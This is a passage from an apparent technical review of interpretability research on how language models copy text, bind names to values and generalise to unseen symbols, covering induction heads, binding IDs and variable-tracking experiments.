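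Such a coincidence could have another cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. This formula performs the same function as the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. With the formula, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

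The strongest evidence comes from switching heads off in trained models. In small models without MLPs, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed to in-context learning, but the researchers considered the evidence that they accounted for most of it only suggestive. They ran no such experiments on their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and had only 15 snapshots of each from training. They describe the evidence for the large models as correlational.

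*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) again found that the ability to continue a repeated sequence appears suddenly, and sooner in larger models. The broader hypothesis has received less support.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two ways of copying text in four language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. One resembles a person copying a sentence letter by letter, and the other resembles a person taking in its words and writing them down again.

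Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that carry a whole word at once, such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The model read random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so that "waxwing" should come next. In a second run, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other tokens and patched in the output of a single head from the first run, at the position just before "w". If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the head had probably carried more than the next token. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they ran the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word and measured only the next token.

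Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. When Llama 2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' evidence that a model assembles a word at the word's last token.

Feucht and colleagues then replaced the output of the highest-scoring heads of each kind with its average over ordinary text. The model saw a list of ten items and had to write a second list, either identical or with each word translated or otherwise changed. For Llama 2-7B, the results were:

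| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | Little change | Much worse |

Either kind of head is enough to copy an English word. But without its 32 strongest token heads, Llama 2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved other phrases around. Llama-3-8B replaced a Python loop with an equivalent one-line expression. It kept the variable names `foo` and `bar`, but programmers often use these as placeholders, so the model may have carried them over as familiar words.

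Copying an invented name probably depends more on the token heads. Feucht and colleagues used names of known people and things to find the concept heads, and the task that models failed without token heads was the one with meaningless strings. These strings were random pairs such as "any insp", though, and "blick" is much more like a word. If Busigin and Pinter are right that models can combine pieces into a usable vector without a stored entry, concept heads might be able to copy "blick" too.

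The separation is less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where removing token heads also harmed performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they point out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not have fully separated.

### Which heads matter for worked examples

If a prompt gives the pairs "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and then "early:", the model should answer "late". It can't copy this answer, because the word doesn't occur in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the roles of induction heads and function vector heads in such tasks. The output of a function vector head represents the task itself.

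Researchers identified function vector heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as antonyms. They then inserted the average into new prompts whose answers had been shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head had supplied information about the task. Feucht and colleagues use translation to show how these heads differ from concept heads. When they patched concept heads from a prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word, the model gave the Chinese for "child". When they patched function vector heads between translation prompts, the word stayed the same and the output language changed.

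Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Switching off function vector heads reduced accuracy much more than switching off induction heads, especially in larger models. Because some heads behave partly like both, the researchers repeated the experiment but left the strongest heads of the other kind on. In models above 1 billion parameters, switching off induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads.

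This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it seems to, because they measured how much predictions improve over the course of a text, whereas Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten worked examples. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Copying improves predictions in ordinary text because names and phrases often repeat.

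Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out with high induction scores and then lost them, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

Şahin and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by interfering with training. They trained two models of 1 billion parameters on the same text, but one got no training signal at positions where copying from an earlier pair of tokens would correctly predict the next token. These positions made up 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the other model 13.3%. A third model, which got no training signal at the same number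 of randomly chosen positions, reached 93.5%, so having less training signal did not by itself cause the drop.

On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the model with less training in copying scored 19.5%, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the worked examples did not contain the correct answer, so copying could not help, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. It also developed function vector heads, which suggests that a model doesn't need to form strong induction heads first. However, it still had some weaker induction heads, and the main results come from one training run per model.

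To answer with the value of "blick", a model has to retrieve it from the prompt, and the model with less training in copying did worse on most tasks of that type. Yin and Steinhardt's main result is an average over 19 tasks, only four of which concern binding, so it provides little evidence about how important induction heads are for looking up a name.

### Where copying stops

Suppose that a circuit can match a name across the equals sign and copy the value. The following examples show how far this would get it:

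| Prompt | What the circuit promotes | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` | 7 | 7 |
| `blick = 7; blick = 3; print(blick)` | 7 and 3 | 3 |
| `blick = 7; dorf = blick; print(dorf)` | blick | 7 |
| `wug dax wug, zam tiv` | Nothing, since "tiv" is new | zam |
| The first prompt, after worked examples in which `print` gives the other variable's value | 7 | 3 |

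In the second prompt, both numbers carry a record of "blick", so the model can't choose between them by matching the name alone. It also needs to know which assignment came later. Kamath and colleagues raise the same problem for a text with several titled names, but don't settle how position affects the match. The third prompt requires a second lookup that starts from the result of the first.

The fourth prompt requires the model to represent "zam" as the item that comes back. An induction head can't do this by matching tokens, because "zam" and "tiv" have no earlier occurrence to copy from. Researchers attribute this ability to symbolic induction heads, which work with roles instead of particular tokens. In the last prompt, copying finds the value that belongs to the name, but the model has to infer a different rule from the worked examples.

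Induction heads can do somewhat more when they match earlier text approximately. Olsson and colleagues describe one that labels lines such as "purple snake: 2", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from the colon went to earlier lines of the right category. The same head could also copy random sequences. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches the ends of lines of verse by sound. At "gleam" it attended to the line break after "dream" and promoted another line break. Only the matching was approximate, and the copying worked as in an ordinary induction head.

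This flexibility depends on what the model learned about the words in training. It can match "purple snake" with "green lizard" because it learned that purple and green are colours. For "blick", it has only the spelling and the information in the prompt.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* found that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters copied random sequences less accurately the further apart the two copies were. An assignment many lines earlier may therefore be harder to retrieve, even if the name occurs only once and the rule is obvious.

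### A stored procedure for new content

An induction circuit's weights let it compare the current token with the record each earlier position holds of the token before it, and then copy the token at the matching position. Elhage and colleagues found both operations in the weights of their two-layer model, where the matching matrices favoured identical tokens and the copying matrices tended to raise the score of whatever token the head attended to. These operations are not specific to "blick", whose link to 7 exists only in the activations.

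Models have to learn the procedure in training, and not all of them do. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), no induction heads formed within the first billion tokens when the model saw only 4, 8 or 16 tokens at a time, or when only 30% of the text segments contained a repeated pair of tokens.

One could describe the result as a template with two slots, [A][B] … [A] → [B], in which "blick" fills A and 7 fills B. The template for reversing a list in Swaminathan and colleagues' graph stores a complete path, but the induction circuit stores only the rule that what followed a token before will follow it again. The circuit can apply this rule at every position of a sequence unlike anything in the training data.

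A and B can't be just any tokens, though. Copying can fail altogether for a token that never appeared in training, and Feucht and colleagues took their random tokens from real documents to avoid ones that were rare in the models' training data.

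## Keeping several names apart and following one name to another

To predict what `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` prints, a model needs some record of which number belongs to which name. The vector at 7 could contain information about "blick", which is the kind of record an induction head matches. Alternatively, the model could number the pairs and mark both "blick" and 7 as part of the first pair. Researchers have found evidence for both, and models seem to use them together in long lists.

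### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked with two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia, and ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30B. A typical prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to link Bob to Thailand before it can answer "Bangkok". Feng and Steinhardt call the people entities and the countries attributes, and propose this mechanism:

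1. The model assigns each pair an abstract label, the binding ID, which doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair.
2. At the entity's position, it stores the entity together with the ID.
3. At the attribute's position, it stores the attribute together with the same ID.
4. When a question names an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the matching ID.

They also propose that each ID is a pair of vectors, which the model simply adds to its representations of the entity and the attribute. For entity e and attribute a in pair k, the activations would be:

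- at the entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- at the attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms depend only on the word, and the b terms only on the number of the pair.

In the first experiment, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those from another prompt, whose first sentence named a different country, such as Greece. They left the activations at the rest of the description unchanged. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still linked Bob to Thailand. The other prompt was about other people, so the new activations contained no record of Alice's name. With only two pairs, the model can therefore find the right country without a record of the name at the country's position.

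The second experiment changed the apparent positions of the activations. These models encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every attention layer, so researchers can make an activation seem to come from a different position without changing its content. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person it belonged to.

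The third experiment exchanged the IDs themselves. An ID vector is never available on its own, because each activation also represents a word. However, if we average the activations of many second countries and subtract the average for many first countries, the words cancel out and the difference between the two IDs remains. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second. They did the same for the people. The table gives the share of answers that were correct according to the original text, after a correction for the model's general preference for later countries:

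| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently linked each person to the other person's country, since a model that had merely lost the information would still be right about half the time. If both sets of IDs are swapped, they match again and the errors disappear. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because damage to the model can't explain why a second swap corrects the errors caused by the first.

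The model also used the exchanged bindings in further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B had to work out which colour Elizabeth likes from a question listing the favourite colour of the person living in each of several cities. It was right in 73% to 79% of cases. Exchanging one set of IDs reduced this to 24% to 28%, and exchanging both restored it to at least 71%.

### One set of labels for many tasks

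IDs from one kind of text also work in another. Feng and Steinhardt took prompts with three people and three countries and replaced the differences between the IDs with ones they had estimated from other tasks. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Source of the IDs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Sentences that list all the people before all the countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
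| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |
| No IDs | 30% |

The biographies are unusual because each attribute is about a sentence long. Among the other tasks, even labels taken from "the square is green" could keep Alice's country apart from Bob's. A label like "second pair" seems more widely usable than a slot in Swaminathan and colleagues' clone-structured graph, which belongs to one template, such as the reversal of a five-letter list. During training, the model learns the directions that represent the label, but the prompt determines which name receives it.

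Binding IDs aren't the only method. Feng and Steinhardt gave a multiple-choice task to Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on instructions. The prompt assigns a letter to each option, such as C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", and then presents a film review. The researchers copied activations into this prompt from one with the letters swapped. Copying only those at the last piece of each option, such as "ative" in "Negative", and at the space after it made the model use the swapped letters almost every time. Those tokens and the order of the options were the same in both prompts, so the activations must have contained the letter or something specific to it. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

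### The order of the pairs

Feng and Steinhardt showed that the labels exist, but not what distinguishes one from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels mainly represent order. They gave Llama 2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and collected the activations at the box named in the question. In the middle layers, these activations were ordered along a single direction by the box's position in the list, regardless of its letter.

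Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The list continued with a coat, a string, a watch and some meat:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer for Box Z | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answer moves down the list as the activation moves along the direction. At the third step, the model repeats "map" and then skips "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step can stay within the same range or skip the next one.

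This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model doesn't depend on position, because order and position are different. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of a sentence moves every box several tokens to the right, but the second box is still second. To separate order from position, Dai and colleagues used filler text like this, along with prompts in which boxes at different places in the list had the same token position. Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions only after the model had formed its activations. By then, an activation could already include a label such as "second", which would move with it.

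A model sometimes needs more than one label to identify an item. If a passage gives the city where Jose was born and the city where he lives now, the label "first person" fits both cities. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in the activations with one coordinate for the person and another for the relation. When the researchers moved an activation into a different cell of this grid, the model predicted the attribute that belonged to that cell.

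### Three ways to search a long list

If order is a matter of degree, neighbouring places in a long list should be easy to confuse. Feng and Steinhardt had already seen that models can't tell two items apart if their ID vectors are too close together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order is a reliable guide only near the two ends. They distinguish three mechanisms:

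- The positional mechanism looks for the answer in, say, the second group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the answer in the group that contains the word from the question.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

In an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same word, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that make them disagree. Here is one such pair:

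| Group | Original prompt | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

In the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source prompt into the original one. This vector may contain "second group", "the group with Ann", a pointer to "pie", or some mixture of these. The model then continues with the original list, where the second group contains jam and Ann's group contains ale. Its answer shows which signal was strongest. "Jam" indicates position, "ale" the lexical mechanism and "pie" the reflexive one. "Tea" would mean that the patch had no effect.

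In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were words from groups near the position in the patch, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same difference between the ends and the middle in this model using another method.

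This also fits the results for Alice and Bob. In a list of two, every pair is at one end, so position is enough to identify it. The name should matter more as the list gets longer.

The model uses one of the other two mechanisms, depending on the order of words within a group. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can carry a trace of "Tim", because "Tim" comes first. To answer what Tim loves, the model can look for that trace. This doesn't work for answering who loves tea, because the vector at "Tim" can't contain a word that comes after it. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", so the model can find the earlier "tea" and follow its pointer.

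By the same logic, a model can complete `print(blick)` with a lexical search, since names come before their values in an assignment. In the RULER example, the model has to find all the variables with the value 71476, so it goes from value to name, which would require pointers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test either prompt, but one of their tasks uses Python dictionaries.

In the pair of prompts above, "pie" is the correct answer to the source prompt, so the patch might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer didn't occur anywhere in the original list. Patching the same layer no longer produced the source answer, as one would expect if the patch contained a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did produce it. The model could therefore output a word from outside the list, but it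 hadn't yet retrieved one before that later layer.

### How well the three mechanisms predict a model's answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives every group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve around i_P, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w set the strength of each signal. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula treats position as an approximate signal and the other two as exact.

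They fitted the weights and the width to Gemma-2-2B's outputs on one task, about which musician played which music on which instrument. The data covered all 8,000 combinations of three pointers in a list of 20, with 150 patches for each. On combinations they had set aside, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. Position alone reached 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong in the middle of the list.

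The 0.95 figure measures how well the formula predicts the model's behavior when the researchers force its signals to disagree, not how often the model answers correctly. The similarity fell to about 0.67 without the positional term and to 0.85 with a sharp position in place of the bell curve. On a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

The overall pattern appeared more widely, in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of these models on all ten tasks. It also seems to depend more on the number of groups than on the length of the text, since padding short lists to the length of the longest one changed the results only slightly. But when the list contained about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half, except for the first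 group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

To find such signals inside the attention heads, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compared query-key pairs that agree on one feature with pairs that differ only in that feature. They multiplied each query by its key, averaged the products within each group and subtracted one average from the other, which left the part of the match that depends on the feature. They first tried this on single heads that they had trained on artificial data with two known features. When they swapped both features between two keys, all the attention moved from one item to the other. They then used the method to locate binding features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

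### Following a chain of assignments

The prompt `blick = 7; dorf = blick; print(dorf)` requires two lookups, because the value of "dorf" is another name. Wu and colleagues designed programs to test this kind of lookup. Each program has 16 assignments and a last line such as `#z:`, which prompts for the value of z. Each assignment sets a variable to a digit or to the value of an earlier variable, and the answer is between one and four assignments away. The other assignments are distractors, some of which branch off the relevant chain.

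The model is a transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. Its only training data were 450,000 of these programs with their answers, so it could not have learned about variables from ordinary code. It went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answered with a digit, but almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly gave the number on line 1 or line 2 |
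| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | Followed the assignments |

The shortcuts in the second phase worked well because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. Line 1 always contains a number, because there is no earlier variable to refer to. The generator also favoured long chains, which tend to begin near the top. In this phase, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. It did better on long chains than on short ones, even though long chains require more lookups. Five further training runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases.

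Wu and colleagues traced how the finished model follows a chain of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, scattered among distractors. They patched the residual stream with activations from a run in which another digit replaced the 8. The positions where this changed the answer to the new digit trace the value's path from the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, the `q` in `z = q`, the `z` in the question, and finally the colon, where the model answers.

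The researchers also patched individual heads, using only programs whose answer comes after line 2. Head 6.5 is the fifth head in layer 6:

| Step | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First lookup | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third lookups | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Transfer to the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third lookup, so it seems to fetch the value of whatever name is at the current position rather than perform one fixed step of the chain. This could work because, as found earlier, the vector after an equals sign contains the variable's name as well as its value. The `b` in `q = b` can match the name "b" stored at the 8, much as an induction head matches a repeated token.

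The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In chains of four assignments, patching could not trace the value past the second, even though the model's answers were almost always correct. The model also remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer wasn't on line 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of a systematic method. But the lookups they traced start in layer 6 and take about one layer each, so 13 of them would not fit in the model's 12 layers. Perhaps the model can combine several lookups into one. The test may also be easier than it looks, because a chain of 13 in a program with 16 assignments leaves only three others, and so few competing numbers.

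### The shortcuts that survived

The model kept its first shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, layer 1 already moves the number to the final colon, without tracing names. From the second phase to the end of training, patching that position changed the answer in more than 80% of such programs. The systematic method developed alongside the shortcut and overrides it when it would give the wrong answer.

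The same division appears when program length changes. The model had trained only on programs with 16 assignments. On shorter or longer programs, it stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but its accuracy on line-1 answers dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17. It failed on the answers that should be easiest to find because it relied on a shortcut that works only near the training length.

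Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its final method on top of its earlier ones instead of replacing them. That is true of the shortcut for line 1, but their patching suggests that the shortcut for line 2 mattered only early on, after which the systematic method took over.

A correct answer to `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` doesn't show that a model used the name, because it could get the same answer by always giving the first number. The models Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied rely mostly on position at the beginning of a list. Testing whether the name matters requires asking about "dorf" too, changing the order of the assignments and adding several more names.

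### When a binding changes

Programs can also reassign a variable, as in `blick = 7; blick = 3`. This never happens in Wu and colleagues' training data if each letter keeps a single value. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a related change in text. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next come an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R and a question about what Box R contains.

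A model could update its bindings as soon as it reads about the swap, or leave them unchanged and account for the swap only when the question comes. Oh and Demberg's results favour the second possibility. When they patched in activations from prompts that should lead to a different answer, the effect was stronger at the colon before the answer than at the full stop after the swap. The word "sock" also reached the answer from its first mention without passing through an updated record for Box R. In terms of binding IDs, the model seems to turn "the first box" into "the second box" and then look up the second item in the original list.

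In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right item in 89% of cases. The full model was right in 100% of cases, and random sets of 38 heads averaged 34%, about the same as guessing among three items. One group of these heads determines where attention goes. When Oh and Demberg shifted the heads' queries from one binding ID to another, the ID that received the most attention changed as intended in 47% of cases. Shifting the keys instead had the intended effect in 31%. Shifting both, so that the queries and keys matched again, changed it in only 12%, compared with 6% for shifts in a random direction.

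This supports Feng and Steinhardt's suggestion that certain heads might compare binding IDs. But the same test gave less clear results in Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models. The effects were weak in Gemma, while in the Llama models the keys mattered much more than the queries and shifting both didn't cancel the effect. The prompts were also simple, with single letters as names and a single swap in the main experiments.

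In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for texts in which several operations put items into containers, move them or remove them. The models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of keeping a running record of the contents. For removals, they used a general tag that suppresses the item. This explained several kinds of mistakes, which Tang and colleagues then confirmed.

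Wu and colleagues' small transformer doesn't seem to keep a full record of the variables' values either. They trained linear classifiers to read every variable's value from the model's activations at the end of each line, but even in the best layer, the classifiers got only 31% of the assigned values right. The values may be stored in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or be spread over several positions. Still, the patching results suggest that the model doesn't need a full record, because it can answer by following the one chain the question is about.

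### New pairings of known names

All 26 variable names in Wu and colleagues' programs appeared in the model's training data. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model without about 26 of the 260 possible combinations of a letter and a digit, and tested it on those too. It learned as quickly as the original model and became about as accurate.

This is good evidence that the model can bind a familiar name to a value it has never had before, but little evidence of how the model would handle a new name. The directions that represent names in this model come from a classifier for the 26 known letters. A 27th symbol might have no direction of its own, or one that the heads can't match.

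In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) plot what they call the binding subspace in Qwen2.5-7B. They identify the model in their appendix as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the version for code. They collected activations from 1,000 random programs with the variables a to z, and the plot has a separate cluster for each letter. Zhao and Du read this as proof that the model has abstract representations of variables. However, they took the activations at the positions of the letters, where the model has just processed the letter. Before plotting the activations, they also selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted the letter. One would expect this procedure to produce clusters even if the model did not represent the variables' values.

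The picture is therefore evidence that the model can tell the letters apart across different programs. Wu and colleagues' test was more demanding. They looked for the name at the position of the value, where it could appear only if the model had moved it there. They also checked whether swapping the name changed the answer, whereas Zhao and Du didn't intervene on their subspace.

In another experiment, which gives more evidence about binding, they hid one use of a variable in real Python code and asked the model to fill in the name. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 89.0%. Removing the eight heads that attended most strongly from a variable to its definition lowered the score to 85.3%, while removing eight random heads lowered it to 88.2%. The selected heads therefore help the model find the right variable, but it keeps most of its ability without them.

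The studies of binding IDs have the same limitation as the one with 26 letters. Feng and Steinhardt used common single-token first names, Dai and colleagues drew on fixed pools of one-token names and objects, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used familiar words. If an ID is a separate vector that the model adds to any entity, it should work for "blick" as well. But "blick" consists of several tokens, so the model would have to attach the ID where it assembles the whole name. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because the researchers estimated binding IDs from one half of the entities and applied them to the other half.

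## Symbols that never occurred in training

A token that never occurred in training is a harder test of binding than "blick", which a model receives as familiar pieces. If a model has a template for assignments with an open slot for the name, the slot should accept an unseen token as readily as any other. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi et al., 2024) formalizes this idea and proves that some transformers can meet the requirement.

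### Template tasks

In their definition, a template is a string of ordinary tokens and wildcards, which they write as Greek letters. A substitution map replaces each wildcard with a token. Different wildcards must get different tokens, and none may get a token already in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, because α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, because β would be S, which is already in the template.

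One of their tasks closely resembles the "blick" prompt:

- `α = 1; β = -1; print(α)` has the label +1.
- `α = 1; β = -1; print(β)` has the label −1.

These two programs appear in the training data with many different variable names, and in the test data with names that never occurred in training. Other templates produce word problems ("If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?") or puzzles from intelligence tests. The simplest task is to label a pair of symbols +1 if they are the same (αα) and −1 if they differ (αβ).

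A model passes only if its answer is close to the correct label for every string that matches a template, whichever symbols the string contains. This is stricter than requiring a high average score, which a model could achieve while failing on certain symbols.

### Why attention helps

Suppose a network is trained on AA and BB (+1) and on AB and BA (−1), and is then given CC and CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a plain feed-forward network can't learn to distinguish these two strings, however much training data it gets. Such a network takes in the whole string at once, unlike the MLP inside a transformer layer, and has separate input weights for each symbol in each position. The weights for "C in second position" and "D in second position" stay random because neither symbol appeared in training. Swapping them would turn the output for CC into the output for CD, and training is equally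 likely to produce either version of the network. The average output over training runs is therefore the same for both strings. Since the correct labels are +1 and −1, the expected squared error on at least one string is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0. The proof covers only unseen symbols, so feed-forward networks could still represent roles for symbols seen in training.

A transformer multiplies the vectors at different positions with each other, so it can detect a repeated symbol even if that symbol never occurred in training. For example, the two positions match in both AA and CC, but not in AB or CD.

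The proof for transformers measures how similar two strings are by comparing the features the network computes from them. Renaming the symbols consistently in both strings doesn't change this similarity, so if two strings share no symbols, their similarity depends only on their templates. CC is as similar to most of the training strings as BB is, and the trained network gives it roughly the average label of the training examples for αα. In the feed-forward network, similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. CC and CD share no symbols with the training strings, so the network has no basis for treating them differently.

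For a string x that matches the template z, the theorem bounds the error of the prediction f(x):

|f(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

Here f*(z) is the correct label, n is the number of training examples, and C depends on the task and the architecture. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn), where c is another constant. The number ρ measures the diversity of the names. It is 1 divided by the highest probability of any one token appearing as a substitute in an example. If each program uses two names from a pool of m equally likely ones, ρ is m/2. Increasing the pool from 20 names to 2,000 makes the second term ten times smaller. Adding more programs with the same 20 names would reduce only the first term.

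In *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, Guan and Bradic (2026) proved a similar guarantee for classification, where the model only has to choose the right label. They also showed that generalisation depends on how accidental overlaps between training examples are arranged, as well as on diversity in this sense. With 100 names and two per program, about 4% of all pairs of programs share a name. Two datasets can have the same ρ and equally many overlaps but arrange them differently, for instance by concentrating them in a few programs or among programs with particular labels. If a name happens to occur mostly in programs with the answer +1, it can look like evidence for that answer.

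Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the final layer is trained. All other weights, including the embeddings, keep their random starting values, so a new symbol's embedding is as good as an old one's. This is no longer true once training changes the embeddings. The researchers also trained all the weights of ordinary two-layer transformers, and these too got better at handling new names as the training set grew. But the pool of names grew along with the number of examples, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

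### Copying a new symbol to the output

In the tasks so far, the answer is a number. In the template `α = "γ"; β = "δ"; print(α)`, the answer is the symbol γ, which may never have been a correct answer in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues showed that producing such a symbol is difficult for the model even in the simplest case, where it reads a single symbol and repeats it.

An attention head multiplies what it reads by two matrices, whose product determines what it writes. Training on the copying of A, B and C adds a component to this product for each of them. If eᵢ is the embedding of symbol i, the sum of these components is roughly M = Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ. For a new symbol D, the head then writes:

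M e_D = Σ eᵢ (eᵢ · e_D) ≈ 0

The result is close to zero because random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. Larger embeddings make the problem worse. The remedy is to add bI to the product, where b is a single trainable number and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged:

(M + bI) e_D ≈ b e_D

The output now points towards D. Practice with A, B and C increases b, and b works for every symbol.

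A second trainable number, a, does the same for matching. Adding aI to the product of the query and key matrices raises the attention between two positions when they hold the same symbol. On several template tasks, these changes reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten. Together, a and b build general versions of matching and copying into the architecture, and induction heads rely on both operations.

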